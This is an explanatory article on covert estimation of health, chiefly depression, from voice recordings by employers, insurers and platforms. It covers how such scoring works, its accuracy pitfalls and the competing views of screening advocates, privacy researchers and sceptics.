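# Covert health inference from voice by employers, insurers and platforms

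## How a recording of speech becomes a health score

Covert health inference from voice means estimating someone's health from a recording of their speech when they do not know that anyone is analysing it for that purpose. Illness can change how people breathe, move their tongue and plan a sentence, and software can measure some of those changes. Researchers have built such software for depression, Parkinson's disease, respiratory infection and many other conditions, mostly hoping to catch illness early. The same software can also analyse recordings of a job interview, a call to an insurer or a command to a smart speaker.

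Between 2019 and 2023, case managers at Highmark Health, a US group that combines a health insurer with a hospital network, held recorded calls with members. In *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025) ran about 2,000 of the recordings through software from Ellipsis Health. During each call the case manager had read out the PHQ-9, a nine-question self-report form for depression, so the researchers knew each member's score. They masked that part of the recording and had the software predict the score from the rest. They left out the question on suicidal thoughts, which made the form a PHQ-8, scored from 0 to 24. The predictions were off by about four points on average. The members had consented to recording "for quality and training purposes".

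Software can turn two minutes of a caller's voice into a single number. In Behavioral Health Business' *Ellipsis Health reimagines behavioral health measurement management with voice based tech* (2021), Ellipsis said that its product needs that much speech and that patients agree to use it before an appointment.

### From breath to sound

Air from the lungs vibrates the vocal folds, two flaps of tissue in the larynx. Listeners hear the rate of vibration as pitch. The throat, mouth and nose filter the resulting sound, and the tongue, lips and jaw shape it into vowels and consonants. The brain chooses the words and times their delivery. More than a hundred muscles take part, according to the review *Using voice and speech data in healthcare*.

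Illness can affect speech at any of these points. Someone short of breath speaks in shorter phrases. In heart failure, excess fluid may reach the vocal folds, as the editorial *Advancing vocal biomarkers and voice AI in healthcare* mentions when discussing a study of daily recordings from hospital patients. Sore throats and flu cause hoarseness, coughs and sniffles, which *Personal information inference from voice recordings* (Kröger, Gellrich and colleagues, 2022) lists among the cues that researchers have already used. Parkinson's disease stiffens muscles, and *All I Hear is Noise* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) notes its effects on loudness, pitch, articulation, speech rate and prosody (the melody and rhythm of speech). It can also slow thought, so that the speaker struggles to find words. The psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin wrote a century ago that patients with depression speak "slowly, hesitatingly,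 monotonously". *Depression Markers in Speech* (2026) quotes this passage, then looks for the same slowing in the movements of the speech organs.

It is hard to infer a health condition from a voice because the same features can have different causes. A quiet, flat, slow voice may come from depression, Parkinson's disease, a bad night's sleep, or the speaker's usual way of talking. Yael Bensoussan, a laryngologist who helped lead an effort by 24 experts to agree on definitions, thinks the field is both attractive and hard to define because the voice combines several bodily and mental systems in one signal. Her group distinguishes a vocal measure from a validated vocal biomarker, according to the University of South Florida's *Predicting disease through voice recordings and AI*. People ordinarily use "voice biomarker" more loosely, for any measurable feature of speech, or any score built from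 such features, that is associated with a health condition.

### From sound to score

A phone call usually has two speakers, often recorded on one audio track, so the first step is to isolate the caller's speech. Diarization software does this by marking who speaks when. Ellipsis used a commercial Amazon tool on the Highmark calls and kept only the member's speech for its acoustic model. Karlin and colleagues report that the tool's mistakes carried through to the later steps.

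Next the software cuts the caller's speech into pieces. *Speech Depression Screening via Multi-Scale Feature Enhancement and Emotion-Aware Contrastive Learning* uses 10-second windows. In *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety*, Abramenko, Stein and Vaz (2026) describe a model they built at Kintsugi, another vendor, that takes 30 seconds at a time, so two minutes of speech makes four pieces. Using over 1,400 hours of speech from a health-screening application, Rutowski, Harati and colleagues (2025) found that two systems needed the same minimum amount of speech but stopped benefiting from more speech at different points.

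Each piece then becomes a list of numbers, which can be produced in two ways. The older way is to compute features that an engineer has defined in advance. These include pitch, loudness, speaking rate and the length of pauses. Jitter is small irregularity in the timing of the vocal folds' vibration. If one cycle lasts 5.00 milliseconds and the next 5.05, they differ by 1%. Shimmer is the same kind of irregularity in loudness. Spectral coefficients, the best known being MFCCs (mel-frequency cepstral coefficients), summarise how the energy in a short slice of sound is spread across low and high frequencies. One standard set has 88 such measures and another has 6,373.

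*Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* (Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout, 2026) reviewed 68 studies and found that depressed speakers generally spoke more slowly and quietly, with longer pauses and lower or less variable pitch, though not in every study. Jitter and shimmer were less consistent, and the MFCCs, which 37 of the studies used, showed no consistent direction.

The newer method doesn't define each measurement in advance. Abramenko and colleagues start from Whisper, a speech-recognition model that OpenAI trained on about 680,000 hours of audio, and take the list of numbers it computes internally for each piece of a recording. This list, called an embedding, holds a great deal of information about the sound, but no single number in it has a plain meaning.

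Linking the numbers to illness requires recordings from speakers whose condition is known. Kintsugi's training set held about 44,000 recordings from 23,743 people across the United States, who talked into their own phones and laptops about a favourite holiday or sport and filled in the PHQ-9. The model turns each recording into one number, which is used in training to predict whether the speaker's PHQ-9 score was at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to 27. This pushes the number up as symptoms get worse. A second rule penalises the model for giving two clips of the same voice different scores. This makes the scores more consistent, but they could still reflect a person's microphone rather than their mood, because all of a person's clips came from the same few minutes.

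For the two-minute call, the software scores the four pieces and averages them. Suppose a system that predicts PHQ-8 scores, as Ellipsis's does, gives them 11, 14, 10 and 13. The average is 12, which is above the usual cut-off of 10 for a positive screen, so the caller counts as probably depressed. With a typical error of four points, the caller's own answers could easily have totalled 8 (mild) or 16 (moderately severe).

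The cut-off for labelling someone ill is a choice. A cut-off that catches more ill people also flags more healthy ones. Kintsugi's engineers report their results at the point where the rate of missed ill people equals the rate of wrongly flagged healthy people. This is a convention for comparing models and doesn't indicate which cut-off an insurer or employer would choose. Healio (2024) describes a phone app that gives a score from 0 to 100 and labels everything below 70 "pay attention". In *Method Matters*, the software classifies each snippet of a recording separately, and the cut-off is the number of snippets that must be classified as depressed before the speaker is.

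### What people say and how they say it

A recording captures both what a person says and how they say it, and software can use either or both. Ellipsis uses both. One model analyses the audio, another analyses a machine transcript, and a weighted sum of their outputs gives the prediction. Other vendors stress only the manner of speaking. Axios' *"Voice biomarker" tech analyzes your voice for signs of depression* (2022) explained that such systems analyse how people talk and not what they say, which sounds reassuring to anyone worried about eavesdropping.

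The distinction between analysing how people speak and analysing what they say can blur, as Kintsugi's depression models show. A model given only the transcript reached an AUC of 0.747 (AUC is the chance that a model scores a random ill person above a random healthy one; 0.5 is guessing). The first audio-only model reached 0.740, and combining audio and transcript gave 0.789. For privacy and consent reasons, the company could release only models that do no transcription, so its engineers trained an extra audio network to reproduce, from sound alone, the numbers that a language model computes from the transcript. With this network, the audio-only model reached 0.788. Abramenko and colleagues describe their model as working without linguistic content, which is true of its inputs, but its training taught it to recover some of that content from the sound.

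Researchers tested what the voice contributes by itself by cloning the voices in 590 recordings and having each clone read the same passage from *Frankenstein*. The AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.69, and a passage from *1984* gave 0.67. The voice therefore still carries some signal when everybody says the same words, but part of that signal may be the speaker's apparent age and sex, which a clone copies along with any trace of low mood. In everyday speech, the words seem to matter more than the voice. With 3,151 weekly voice diaries from 284 German-speaking adults, *Scalable depression monitoring with smartphone speech* found that models of the text predicted depression scores best and that audio embeddings added little.

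### Reading an accuracy figure

In 2022 Kintsugi's chief executive, Grace Chang, told Axios that the company's product could detect depression or anxiety "with 80% accuracy" from 20 seconds of speech. An accuracy figure means little without knowing how many of the people tested were ill. If 20 of 100 callers are depressed, software that flags 14 of them and 24 of the 80 healthy callers is 70% accurate. A rule that calls everyone healthy would be 80% accurate without detecting a single depressed caller.

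| Measure | What it is | The software | Calling everyone healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of ill people flagged | 70% | 0% |
| Specificity | Share of healthy people cleared | 70% | 100% |
| Accuracy | Share of all people classed correctly | 70% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | 70% | 50% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of sensitivity and the share of flagged people who are ill | 0.48 | 0 |
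| Weighted F1 | F1 for the ill and for the healthy, averaged by group size | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The useless baseline rule is more accurate than the model and scores almost as high on weighted F1. In *Method Matters*, the best accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 64.2% for a baseline of this kind. Kintsugi's own engineers later reported sensitivity and specificity of about 71% each, measured against the questionnaire, whereas Chang's figure was measured against a clinician's assessment.

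AUC does not depend on a cut-off. Ellipsis's software had an AUC of 0.81 on the Highmark calls it had not trained on. This means that, given a random member who scored 10 or more and a random member who scored less, the software ranks the first higher 81% of the time. At the cut-off where sensitivity and specificity were equal, each was 72%.

All of these measures can come out too high because of leakage, which happens when information about the test cases reaches the model in training. If 100 people give ten clips each and a researcher shuffles the clips before holding back 200 for testing, nearly every test clip comes from someone whose other clips are in the training set, labelled with the diagnosis. Splitting the data by speaker prevents this, as Kintsugi, Highmark, and Jouaiti and Ma all did. Leakage also happens when researchers use the test cases to choose the best features. *Cross-Domain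 Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* avoids this by selecting among its 375 acoustic measures using only the training portion. In the Highmark calls, members' spoken answers to the questionnaire would also reveal the score. Annotators marked those passages for masking, but Karlin and colleagues acknowledge that diarization errors interfered with the removal, so their figures may be slightly too high.

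A recording shortcut is harder to spot. It is a cue, such as room noise, that happens to separate patients from healthy people in one dataset. Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, named it after a horse that seemed to do sums but was reacting to its questioner. In a standard collection of Alzheimer's recordings, software told patients from healthy people with nearly 100% accuracy using only the silent parts.

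Jouaiti and Ma repeated the test on five other collections, and silence often did as well as speech, though the evidence is uneven. On 275 interviews labelled for depression, one set of features gave a weighted F1 of 0.67 from silence and 0.66 from the full audio. Calling everyone healthy would score about 0.66 if the test portion had the same proportion of depressed and healthy people as the whole collection, so neither score necessarily reflects any signal. The stuttering recordings provide better evidence, because silence alone gave 0.89 when the task was to identify where someone had made the recording.

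The obvious check is external validation, which means testing a finished model on people and recordings from a source it was not trained on. A model with an AUC of 0.85 on held-back patients from its own hospital and 0.60 on patients from another has probably learned something specific to the first hospital. Uy and colleagues found that 2 of the 68 studies they reviewed had run such a test, while 60 had done no more than reshuffle their own data.

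### Identity, emotion and illness

Three kinds of voice analysis often go under one name. Speaker identification matches a recording to a voiceprint, a numerical template of one person's voice, and works best with features of the voice that stay the same from day to day. Emotion recognition assigns a feeling or intention to the speaker at the time of the recording. Health inference draws a conclusion about an illness the speaker has not mentioned, which may last weeks or a lifetime.

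Software that verifies speakers well won't necessarily detect illness well. When Abramenko and colleagues used speaker-verification models to detect depression, the AUC was 0.63 to 0.64, compared with 0.67 for a speech-recognition model of about the same size. The speech-recognition model had also been trained on over a hundred times as much audio, which may explain the gap as much as the models' different purposes do.

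Low mood and depression affect the voice in similar ways. Li, Maddala and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Phenotyping of Voice Biomarkers for Psychological States in College Students*, followed 289 students for over two months and found that on days of worse mood a student's voice was quieter and lower than usual, the same signs that depression studies report. *Development of an objective early detection model for depressive symptoms* found that 11 measures from voice-emotion software predicted depressive symptoms in call-center operators a month later, with an AUC of 0.783. An employer who buys an emotion tool may therefore have most of what is needed to infer health.

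A score named for one illness may also not measure that illness specifically. Kintsugi's model gives separate scores for depression and anxiety, but they correlate at 0.999, so in practice they are almost the same measurement. People's answers to the two questionnaires correlate at 0.85. The engineers do not know why the model's scores are so much more closely correlated.

### When the analysis is covert

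"Covert" here describes the analysis, not the recording. If callers are told that the line is recorded but not that software will score the call for depression, the health inference is covert. If they are told about the scoring but have no real alternative, it may be coercive, but it isn't covert. The Highmark project is a borderline case. Its members had answered a depression questionnaire aloud, so they knew that the case manager was asking about their mood, but the consent that Karlin and colleagues describe was for recording and makes no mention of scoring the voice.

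Research participants usually know far more about the recording than people whose voices are analyzed covertly. The students in Li's study had to press a button to record each entry, and only 3 of the 68 studies in Uy's review collected speech in the background of daily life. Most evidence about accuracy therefore comes from people who were speaking for a study.

Few people outside research suspect that this analysis is possible. In a nationally representative UK survey of 683 people, Kröger and colleagues found that 18.7% were at least somewhat aware that a voice recording can reveal physical or mental health, and that 42.5% had never thought about personal information being inferred from speech. Respondents answered after watching a short video on the subject, and people can easily claim to have known something once they have heard it, so awareness before the video may have been lower.

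## Three views of the danger

Advocates of voice analysis think the larger danger is leaving it unused while depression goes unnoticed. Privacy researchers think that anyone who shares a voice recording also shares health information. Sceptics, many of whom build or audit these models, doubt that the scores mean much outside a study and worry about people being wrongly labelled. Only the privacy researchers write mainly about covert use. Advocates usually write about patients and sceptics about datasets, so their arguments don't apply directly to employers or insurers.

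### Screening as a benefit

Grace Chang made the case for screening in Kintsugi's *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, a set of slides for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical software may be sold. According to the slides, depression and anxiety are the leading causes of disability worldwide, yet clinicians screen for them at only 4% of US primary care visits. Unnoticed depression can also raise the cost of treating diabetes or cancer two- to eightfold. Doctors have no quick, objective measure of mood like the one they have for blood pressure. But patients already talk to nurses and doctors by phone, and the software needs only 20 seconds of speech from those calls to prompt the clinician to ask further questions.

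The 4% figure is a share of visits. A patient who sees a doctor five times a year and fills in a questionnaire once has been screened at one visit in five, so the share of patients who go unscreened is probably well below 96%, though the gap is still large.

Chang then argues that an imperfect tool is better than none. If the software ran at every visit and gave a usable answer at only 65% of them, it would still screen about sixteen times as many visits as clinicians do now. This calculation ignores how many of the extra results would be wrong. Chang's slides also give a kappa of 0.28 for the SCID-5, the structured interview that clinicians use to diagnose depression. Kappa measures agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the figure describes agreement between clinicians, no software could match their diagnoses closely, and regulators who demand near-perfection are asking for more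 than psychiatrists achieve. A sceptic could reply that unreliable diagnoses also make it harder to tell whether the software works.

The argument also relies on consent. Chang told Axios that Kintsugi asks patients before switching the analysis on, and that about 80% agree. When the software flags someone, a nurse on the line can follow up, so a person checks the result before anything happens. Neither safeguard is part of the software itself. The slides describe it as running quietly in the background, "invisible to the patient". This saves patients who have agreed from filling in a form, but the software would work the same way on someone who had not been asked.

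In the letter Kintsugi published to announce its closure, Chang still described the aim as bridging "the gap between silent suffering and clinical support". Clinicians who favour voice analysis tend to be more cautious. Guy Fagherazzi, who chairs a European research network on vocal biomarkers and worked with Yael Bensoussan on the shared definitions, sees "enormous potential" in the voice but thinks the field cannot progress without a common language. According to the University of South Florida, the definitions are meant to support later work on validation and regulation. This group supports the use of tested instruments in clinics.

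The case for monitoring is different when the speaker could hurt someone else. Kröger and colleagues list sleepiness, fatigue and drunkenness among the states that researchers have inferred from speech. A lorry driver who is falling asleep endangers other people and may not notice or admit it. Software that listened to the driver's radio calls could raise an alarm. Consent carries less weight in this case, because a voluntary scheme would not protect people from the tired drivers who declined it. But the argument supports compulsory monitoring but not secrecy, since an alarm works just as well when the driver knows about it. It also justifies assessing only whether the driver is fit to drive now, whereas an employer who kept the recordings could later analyse them for signs of depression.

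### Every recording as a disclosure

Tom Bäckström, a speech engineer at Aalto University in Finland, divides what a recording contains into target information, which the listener needs for the task, and side information, which is everything else in the signal. He makes this distinction in *Privacy in Speech Technology* (Bäckström, 2023), a tutorial that the *Proceedings of the IEEE* published in 2025. Someone who phones for a taxi means to give an address, but also reveals a hoarse throat and a tired voice. People can choose their words, but Bäckström classes their state of health as something they cannot control in their speech. Side information is bound up with the message in complicated ways, so the caller cannot send one without the other.

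On this account, the disclosure happens when the recipient gets the audio, whether or not the recipient looks for illness in it, then or years later. Bäckström therefore counts it as a threat to privacy when a company uses a recording it legitimately holds for a purpose the speaker did not expect. Bäckström's example is an insurer that raises premiums because of signs of depression in a customer's voice. The insurer would not have to target anyone in particular, because scanning everybody costs little. Bäckström calls this kind of attack opportunistic and compares it to spam.

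How much a recording gives away can be measured. Bäckström defines a leak as the drop in the listener's uncertainty:

leak = H(X) − H(X|Y)

X is the unknown fact about the speaker, Y is what the listener observes, and H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty, measured here in bits. An insurer might use the same software, with 70% sensitivity and specificity, on the same 100 callers, 20 of whom are depressed. Before the analysis, the insurer's uncertainty about any one caller is 0.72 bits. Afterwards, a flagged caller has a 37% chance of being depressed and a cleared caller a 10% chance, and the average uncertainty falls by about a tenth, to 0.65 bits. This is little information about any one person, but the insurer gains some about every caller, including those the software clears, and the recordings may contain more than this software can extract.

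*Privacy Implications of Voice and Speech Analysis* (Kröger, Lutz and Raschke, 2020) collects findings from many disciplines and lists health, personality, intoxication and even socioeconomic status among the things a voice can reveal. A later survey paper by Kröger and colleagues adds that published research probably understates the danger, because large companies have more money, data and expertise than university teams and often keep their methods secret through non-disclosure agreements. The point about resources is reasonable, but the secrecy is harder to use as evidence, since it can hide a failed product as easily as a successful one.

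Joseph Turow, a media scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, explains how such analysis could become normal. For *The Voice Catchers* (2021), he read over 1,000 trade and news articles, analysed dozens of patents and spoke to 43 people working in or around the industry. His article in The Conversation, *Shhhh, they're listening*, describes a "bait and switch" in which companies sell voice devices cheaply and ask for broad permissions. The companies begin profiling in earnest only after people have come to depend on the devices, under terms that customers accepted before the business existed. Turow told Akst, in *Can our devices learn about our state of mind*, that there can be "no such thing as informed consent" to voice profiling, because people don't know what conclusions they are consenting to. He wants regulators to ban it in marketing, but he accepts voice checks by banks and counts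 diagnosis as one of the technology's benefits.

Turow's objection directly challenges Chang's safeguard, though less than it first seems. A patient who agrees to a depression screen before a nurse's call knows which conclusion the software will draw, while a customer who accepts a device's terms of service does not. The objection applies to open-ended permission, which is also the kind that an employer or insurer could most easily obtain.

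Edward Kang (2021), reviewing Joseph Turow's *The Voice Catchers*, asks what makes this surveillance "differently bad" from other kinds and thinks Turow never quite answers. Couldry and Turow (2022), in *Market-driven voice profiling*, come closer to an answer. They argue that profiling takes away people's autonomy over their own voice, because it infers feelings and beliefs that they have not expressed and might not want to acknowledge. Unlike eavesdropping, which picks up what someone chose to tell somebody else, a health score gives information the speaker never told anyone and may not know.

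Privacy researchers also count the fear of being analysed as a harm in itself. In Aalto University's *Your voice gives away valuable personal information*, Bäckström calls the fear of monitoring, and the resulting loss of dignity, "already psychologically damaging". The tutorial adds that people who feel watched may hold back their political opinions, and that users avoid services they find threatening even when no threat exists. Someone who dreads a depression score may stop phoning a helpline, whether or not the software works or anyone is scoring the calls.

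Covert analysis frightens only those who suspect it, and few people do, so warning the public may create the fear that the warning is about. In Live Science's *Your own voice could be your biggest privacy threat*, Bäckström accepts that talking about the subject could alert would-be abusers as well as the public, but he does so anyway because much of the software is already available.

### Unreliable scores and false labels

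Kang also thinks, as sceptics do, that Turow's heavy reliance on patents and industry insiders leads him to accept too readily that the technology works. A patent lawyer Turow interviewed said that companies sometimes patent a device they will never make, to stop others from making it. Kang wanted to read more about what voice analysis cannot do.

Researchers who audit the models question how accuracy is measured. Most studies of one widely used set of depression interviews report results on the same 56 test participants. Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, warn that researchers can drift towards whatever models, features and cut-offs suit those 56 people, without any intent to cheat. By Jouaiti and Ma's count, only 17 of them are depressed, so detecting one more raises sensitivity by about six percentage points, and a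 lead of that size over another model may be luck.

Leakage and recording shortcuts inflate scores further, and the title of *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed* (2026) sums up the worry about leakage. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) measures how much such errors matter by changing only the evaluation method. The data, the type of model and the search for its settings stay fixed, so any change in the score must come from the method. Jouaiti and Ma use similar reasoning when they compare silence with speech. If illness in the voice drove a model's success, silence should score much lower. They add that a good score from silence does not make speech uninformative.

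Even a sound result from a study may not carry over to a phone call. Uy and colleagues regard the field's central gap as whether a signal keeps its meaning across people, tasks, languages, recording conditions and real conversations. A model built on people describing a picture to a researcher could be wrong about someone disputing a bill in a second language. The review *Using voice and speech data in healthcare* reports a related concern, that analysts who know nothing else about a speaker will misread the voice. A flat tone from a usually cheerful friend means something different than it does from someone who always talks that way.

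Inferring health from voice can harm people by labelling them wrongly. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026) lists unnecessary diagnostic procedures and undue anxiety as consequences for healthy people whom software wrongly flags for dementia. Such errors can also affect some groups more than others, in this case people who speak more than one language.

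In a clinic, a doctor can order a better test and withdraw a wrong label, but covert use removes that chance of correction. A job applicant whom software wrongly marks as depressed is rejected without being told why, has nothing to contest and may get the same result from the next employer who buys the same product. The buyer is also unlikely to notice the mistake, because a rejected applicant never gets to show that the score was wrong.

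Sceptics also expect the people who infer health from voice to do it badly. The Conversation reports that Rita Singh, who studies voice recognition at Carnegie Mellon University, told Turow that easily available machine-learning packages would tempt people with limited skills into shoddy analyses. Axios quotes the anthropologist Beth Semel, who has studied vocal biomarkers since 2015, as writing that AI's ability to identify them is "often oversold", or that the claims gloss over how subjective it is to build these systems. For instance, somebody has to decide which speakers in the training data count as depressed.

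### Common ground

All three groups accept that illness can change a voice, and none defends scoring people in secret. Uy and colleagues state that the gap in the evidence is not about whether speech contains information on mental health. None of the groups thinks the tools are finished. Chang acknowledges this in the slogan "Don't Let Perfect Block Better", and Bäckström thinks the technology for extracting this personal information is "not quite there yet". The editorial *Advancing vocal biomarkers and voice AI in healthcare* calls on researchers to establish the link between voice and illness before anyone trusts an algorithm, and Bensoussan and the auditors would presumably agree.

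People who hold these three views would still disagree about a case in *Security and privacy in speech technology*, Aalto University's textbook for engineering students. A voice assistant analyses its user's speech for health problems without being asked and finds signs of Alzheimer's disease. If it says nothing, the user may miss early care, but telling the user may cause serious distress, and the finding may be wrong. An advocate of screening would worry most about the missed care, a sceptic would worry about the error, and a privacy researcher would ask why the device was checking the user's health.

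### Five questions that divide them

1. Does the signal survive ordinary recordings? Advocates think so, since some vendors train on speech that people record on their own phones. Sceptics expect accuracy to fall once the speakers, microphones and topics change. Kröger and colleagues expect companies to do better than the published studies, and the auditors expect them to do worse. Both could be right about different companies. Kintsugi's decision to publish its models gives outsiders a rare chance to check one of them.

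2. Does weak accuracy protect anyone? It is tempting to think that a tool which barely works is no threat. But an insurer earns money on averages and can profit from a score that is wrong about many individuals, provided that it is right slightly more often than the insurer's existing guess. An employer with 500 applicants for one job may not care how many good ones the software discards. Chang uses the same reasoning for a good purpose, since a weak screen followed by a nurse's questions may still find people whom nobody would have asked.

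3. Is it being done? Bäckström told Live Science of having heard of nobody caught misusing the technology, and of not knowing whether that is because nobody has done it or because nobody has looked. Turow points to call centers, where software already draws conclusions about callers' moods. Kang's point about patents is a warning against treating a company's plans as its practice. Missing evidence is hard to interpret here, since the people affected would not know that they had anything to report.

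4. Can the signal be removed? Bäckström wants devices to send only what a service needs, for instance by turning speech into text on the phone. That would strip out the tone of voice, but much of the evidence of depression lies in the words. Tone also carries meaning that the speaker intends, so removing it has a price. And if the sceptics are right that some models respond to the microphone or the room, a filter that disguises the voice may leave the score unchanged.

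5. Does the law reach it? Chang's complaint about regulators is that they are slow to approve a medical product. Covert scoring by an employer may never come before them. Turow thinks that rules based on consent will fail because people agree to terms they cannot evaluate, and so prefers a ban. Kröger and colleagues want the law to treat an inference about a person as that person's data. A ban on analysing voices would stop accurate and inaccurate scores alike. A rule against discrimination on grounds of illness protects the people whom the software correctly identifies, and it is less obvious what it offers a healthy applicant who was rejected for a depression that never existed.

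## Detecting depression from speech

Researchers have looked for depression in the voice far more often than for any other mental illness. Of the 68 studies that Uy and colleagues reviewed, 56 examined depression and nine examined anxiety, the next most common. Outsiders can check depression software more directly than most software of this kind, because Kintsugi has published a model that other researchers have run on their own recordings.

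### What changes in a depressed voice

Speaking rate and loudness have the best record as indicators of depression. In one study that Uy and colleagues reviewed, both features tracked the severity of depression across several countries and languages.

The evidence on pitch is weaker, although 47 of the 68 studies measured it. *The Role of Voice Acoustics in Depression Assessment* (Cantor-Cutiva, Carrillo-González and colleagues, 2026) pooled the six studies that gave an average pitch for both a depressed group and a comparison group. The depressed speakers' voices were 1.82 Hz lower, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.56). For a woman who speaks at around 200 Hz, that is about a sixth of a semitone. The direction of the difference varied between studies. Depressed women in an Iranian study had higher voices than the comparison group (215 Hz against 206), while depressed patients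 in an American study had lower voices (142 Hz against 151). One of the six studies compared people with rheumatoid arthritis, only some of them depressed, with healthy volunteers. The pooled result also covers only average pitch. A flat voice is one whose pitch varies little, and too few studies reported variation to pool the figures.

Longer pauses are among the most common findings, but total pause time depends on how much a person says. In *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, Menne, Dörr and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 patients with major depression and 71 healthy people at psychiatric departments in Aachen and Oldenburg, Germany. Each person told one story about a good event in their life and one about a bad event. In the bad-event stories, patients paused for a total of 47 seconds on average, compared with 17 for healthy people. But the patients' recordings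 were also longer, averaging 81 seconds and 175 words, compared with 31 seconds and 72 words. Based on these averages, silence filled about 58% of a patient's recording and 56% of a healthy person's, so most of the extra pausing came from telling a longer story.

The word counts also go against the general pattern, since Uy and colleagues found that depressed people usually say less. Menne and colleagues suggest that their patients were ruminating, because they used more words but a less varied vocabulary. The length of the stories could also explain some of the reduced variety, as people repeat more words the longer they talk.

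Jitter and shimmer did worse. In the stories about bad events, patients in Aachen had more shimmer than healthy people, while patients in Oldenburg had less. Menne and colleagues argue that poor control of the larynx could only raise shimmer, so the Oldenburg result must have another cause. The two sites used different tablets in different rooms, and nobody fixed the distance between mouth and microphone.

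All these changes are small compared with the ordinary differences between people. One team whose work is covered in the review by Uy and colleagues found that most of the variation in its recordings reflected the speaker's sex and identity, not depression.

### What the questionnaire measures

To train or test software, researchers need to know who is depressed, and many rely on the PHQ-8 or PHQ-9 questionnaires. In *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression*, Maran, Braquehais and colleagues (2025) reviewed 105 studies, 51 of which used one of the two. Respondents rate how often they have had each of a list of problems in the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day". The list includes poor sleep, tiredness, changes in appetite and trouble concentrating, as well as low mood and loss of interest.

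Someone who marks 3 each for sleep, tiredness and appetite and 1 for concentration reaches the cut-off of 10 without reporting low mood. A new parent or a night-shift worker might answer this way. Two people with the same score can therefore have quite different problems, and software that predicts only the total cannot distinguish them.

A positive result on the PHQ-9, a depression screening questionnaire, is not a diagnosis. Judged against diagnostic interviews, about 85% of people with major depression score 10 or more, and about 85% of people without it score below 10, according to a pooled analysis cited in *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument*. Software trained on PHQ-9 scores can reproduce the questionnaire's errors and make additional ones.

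If the software matches the questionnaire's result for 71% of people on each side of the cut-off of 10, as Kintsugi's does, and its errors are unrelated to the questionnaire's, it will find fewer than 71% of people with depression. Of 100 people with diagnosed depression, 85 score 10 or more, and the software flags 60 of them. It also flags 4 of the 15 who score below 10, for a total of about 64.

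People also misreport their symptoms. *Estimating Depressive Symptom Class from Voice* (2023) gives the example of someone who hides symptoms for fear of losing pay or promotion. An employer could see this as a reason to prefer analyzing the voice, which is harder to control. Karlin and colleagues found some support for that view in the Highmark calls. In 42 calls, the software's estimate differed from the member's questionnaire score by at least two severity bands. Therapists who listened without knowing either result agreed with the software twice as often as with the questionnaire.

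But the therapists heard the same material the software analyzed, with the questionnaire cut out. If a member had mentioned sleepless nights only when the case manager asked, neither assessment would have included it. The comparison also covers only the calls with the largest disagreements, about 2% of the total.

Other studies use a psychiatrist's diagnosis or a scale that a clinician fills in. Uy and colleagues counted 45 studies of this kind and 20 that relied on self-report alone. They caution that finding the same change in the voice in two studies does not count as repeating a result if the studies define depression differently.

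### How Kintsugi built and tested its model

Kintsugi's engineers had recordings and questionnaires from 34,457 adults across all 50 US states, and set aside 5,353 people for the final test. Abramenko and colleagues report that speakers talked about neutral topics on their own devices and that the company asked them to avoid background noise. Recordings lasted 56 seconds on average, and each contained only one voice.

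The speakers' average PHQ-9 score was 8.7, close to the cut-off of 10, and many scored within a point or two of it. This makes the task harder than telling hospital patients from healthy volunteers, and closer to what an insurer or employer would face.

The engineers started from the small English version of Whisper. They kept its original weights fixed and trained small add-on modules, along with new layers that convert Whisper's numerical output into depression and anxiety scores. This first version reached 67.5% sensitivity and specificity. After a few passes through the data, it began to overfit to the training speakers and did worse on new ones. Changing the training settings altered how soon this happened but not the best result.

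Penalising the model for scoring two clips of the same person differently raised the figure to 69.7%. The engineers then trained an audio model to copy the scores of a larger system that also had the transcript, and reached 70.3%. The version they released, which adds the network that imitates a language model, reached 71.1%. The whole series of improvements added less than four percentage points.

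Abramenko and colleagues do not expect 30 seconds of speech on any topic to determine someone's questionnaire score, so better engineering may do little to improve predictions from recordings this short. Their headline figures are averages over two tasks, identifying people who score 10 or more and identifying those who score 15 or more. The share of flagged people who have depression depends on how common it is among those screened.

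Abramenko and colleagues give no result for a model that uses only age and sex. Both affect how a voice sounds and how people answer questions about mood, so some of the tested model's AUC of 0.788 may come from them.

Mazur and colleagues published a peer-reviewed study of an earlier Kintsugi model in the *Annals of Family Medicine* in 2025. Its title describes a tool to detect "signals consistent with moderate to severe depression". *The VOICE-DEP study protocol* (Zabalza-Zudaire, Sayar-Beristain and colleagues, 2026) lists it as a study of 14,898 people, recorded at one point in time on their own devices. Abramenko and colleagues call it the largest voice-biomarker study. Its size makes the accuracy estimate more precise, but its design cannot show whether the score changes as someone gets better or worse, or whether screening helped anyone. As in the later model's test, its participants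 were recording themselves for a study.

### Depression or general distress

The voice-cloning experiment was meant to show what the model responds to. When the clones read from the two novels, sensitivity and specificity fell from about 70% to 62%, and the AUC fell too. Abramenko and colleagues had never trained the model on synthetic speech or on people reading novels aloud, so some of the drop may come from unfamiliar material rather than the missing words. The experiment also cannot show that the signal left in the cloned voices is depression.

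The correlation of 0.999 between the model's depression and anxiety scores raises the same doubt. Separate final layers produce the two scores, and the engineers trained those layers on separate questionnaires, the PHQ-9 for depression and the seven-question GAD-7 for anxiety. Many people's answers show noticeably more anxiety than depression, or the reverse. If the recordings held a clear sign of depression that anxiety lacks, training should have pushed the scores apart, though the layers the two scores share may have already discarded such a sign. In either case, the released model cannot distinguish someone who is anxious from someone who is depressed.

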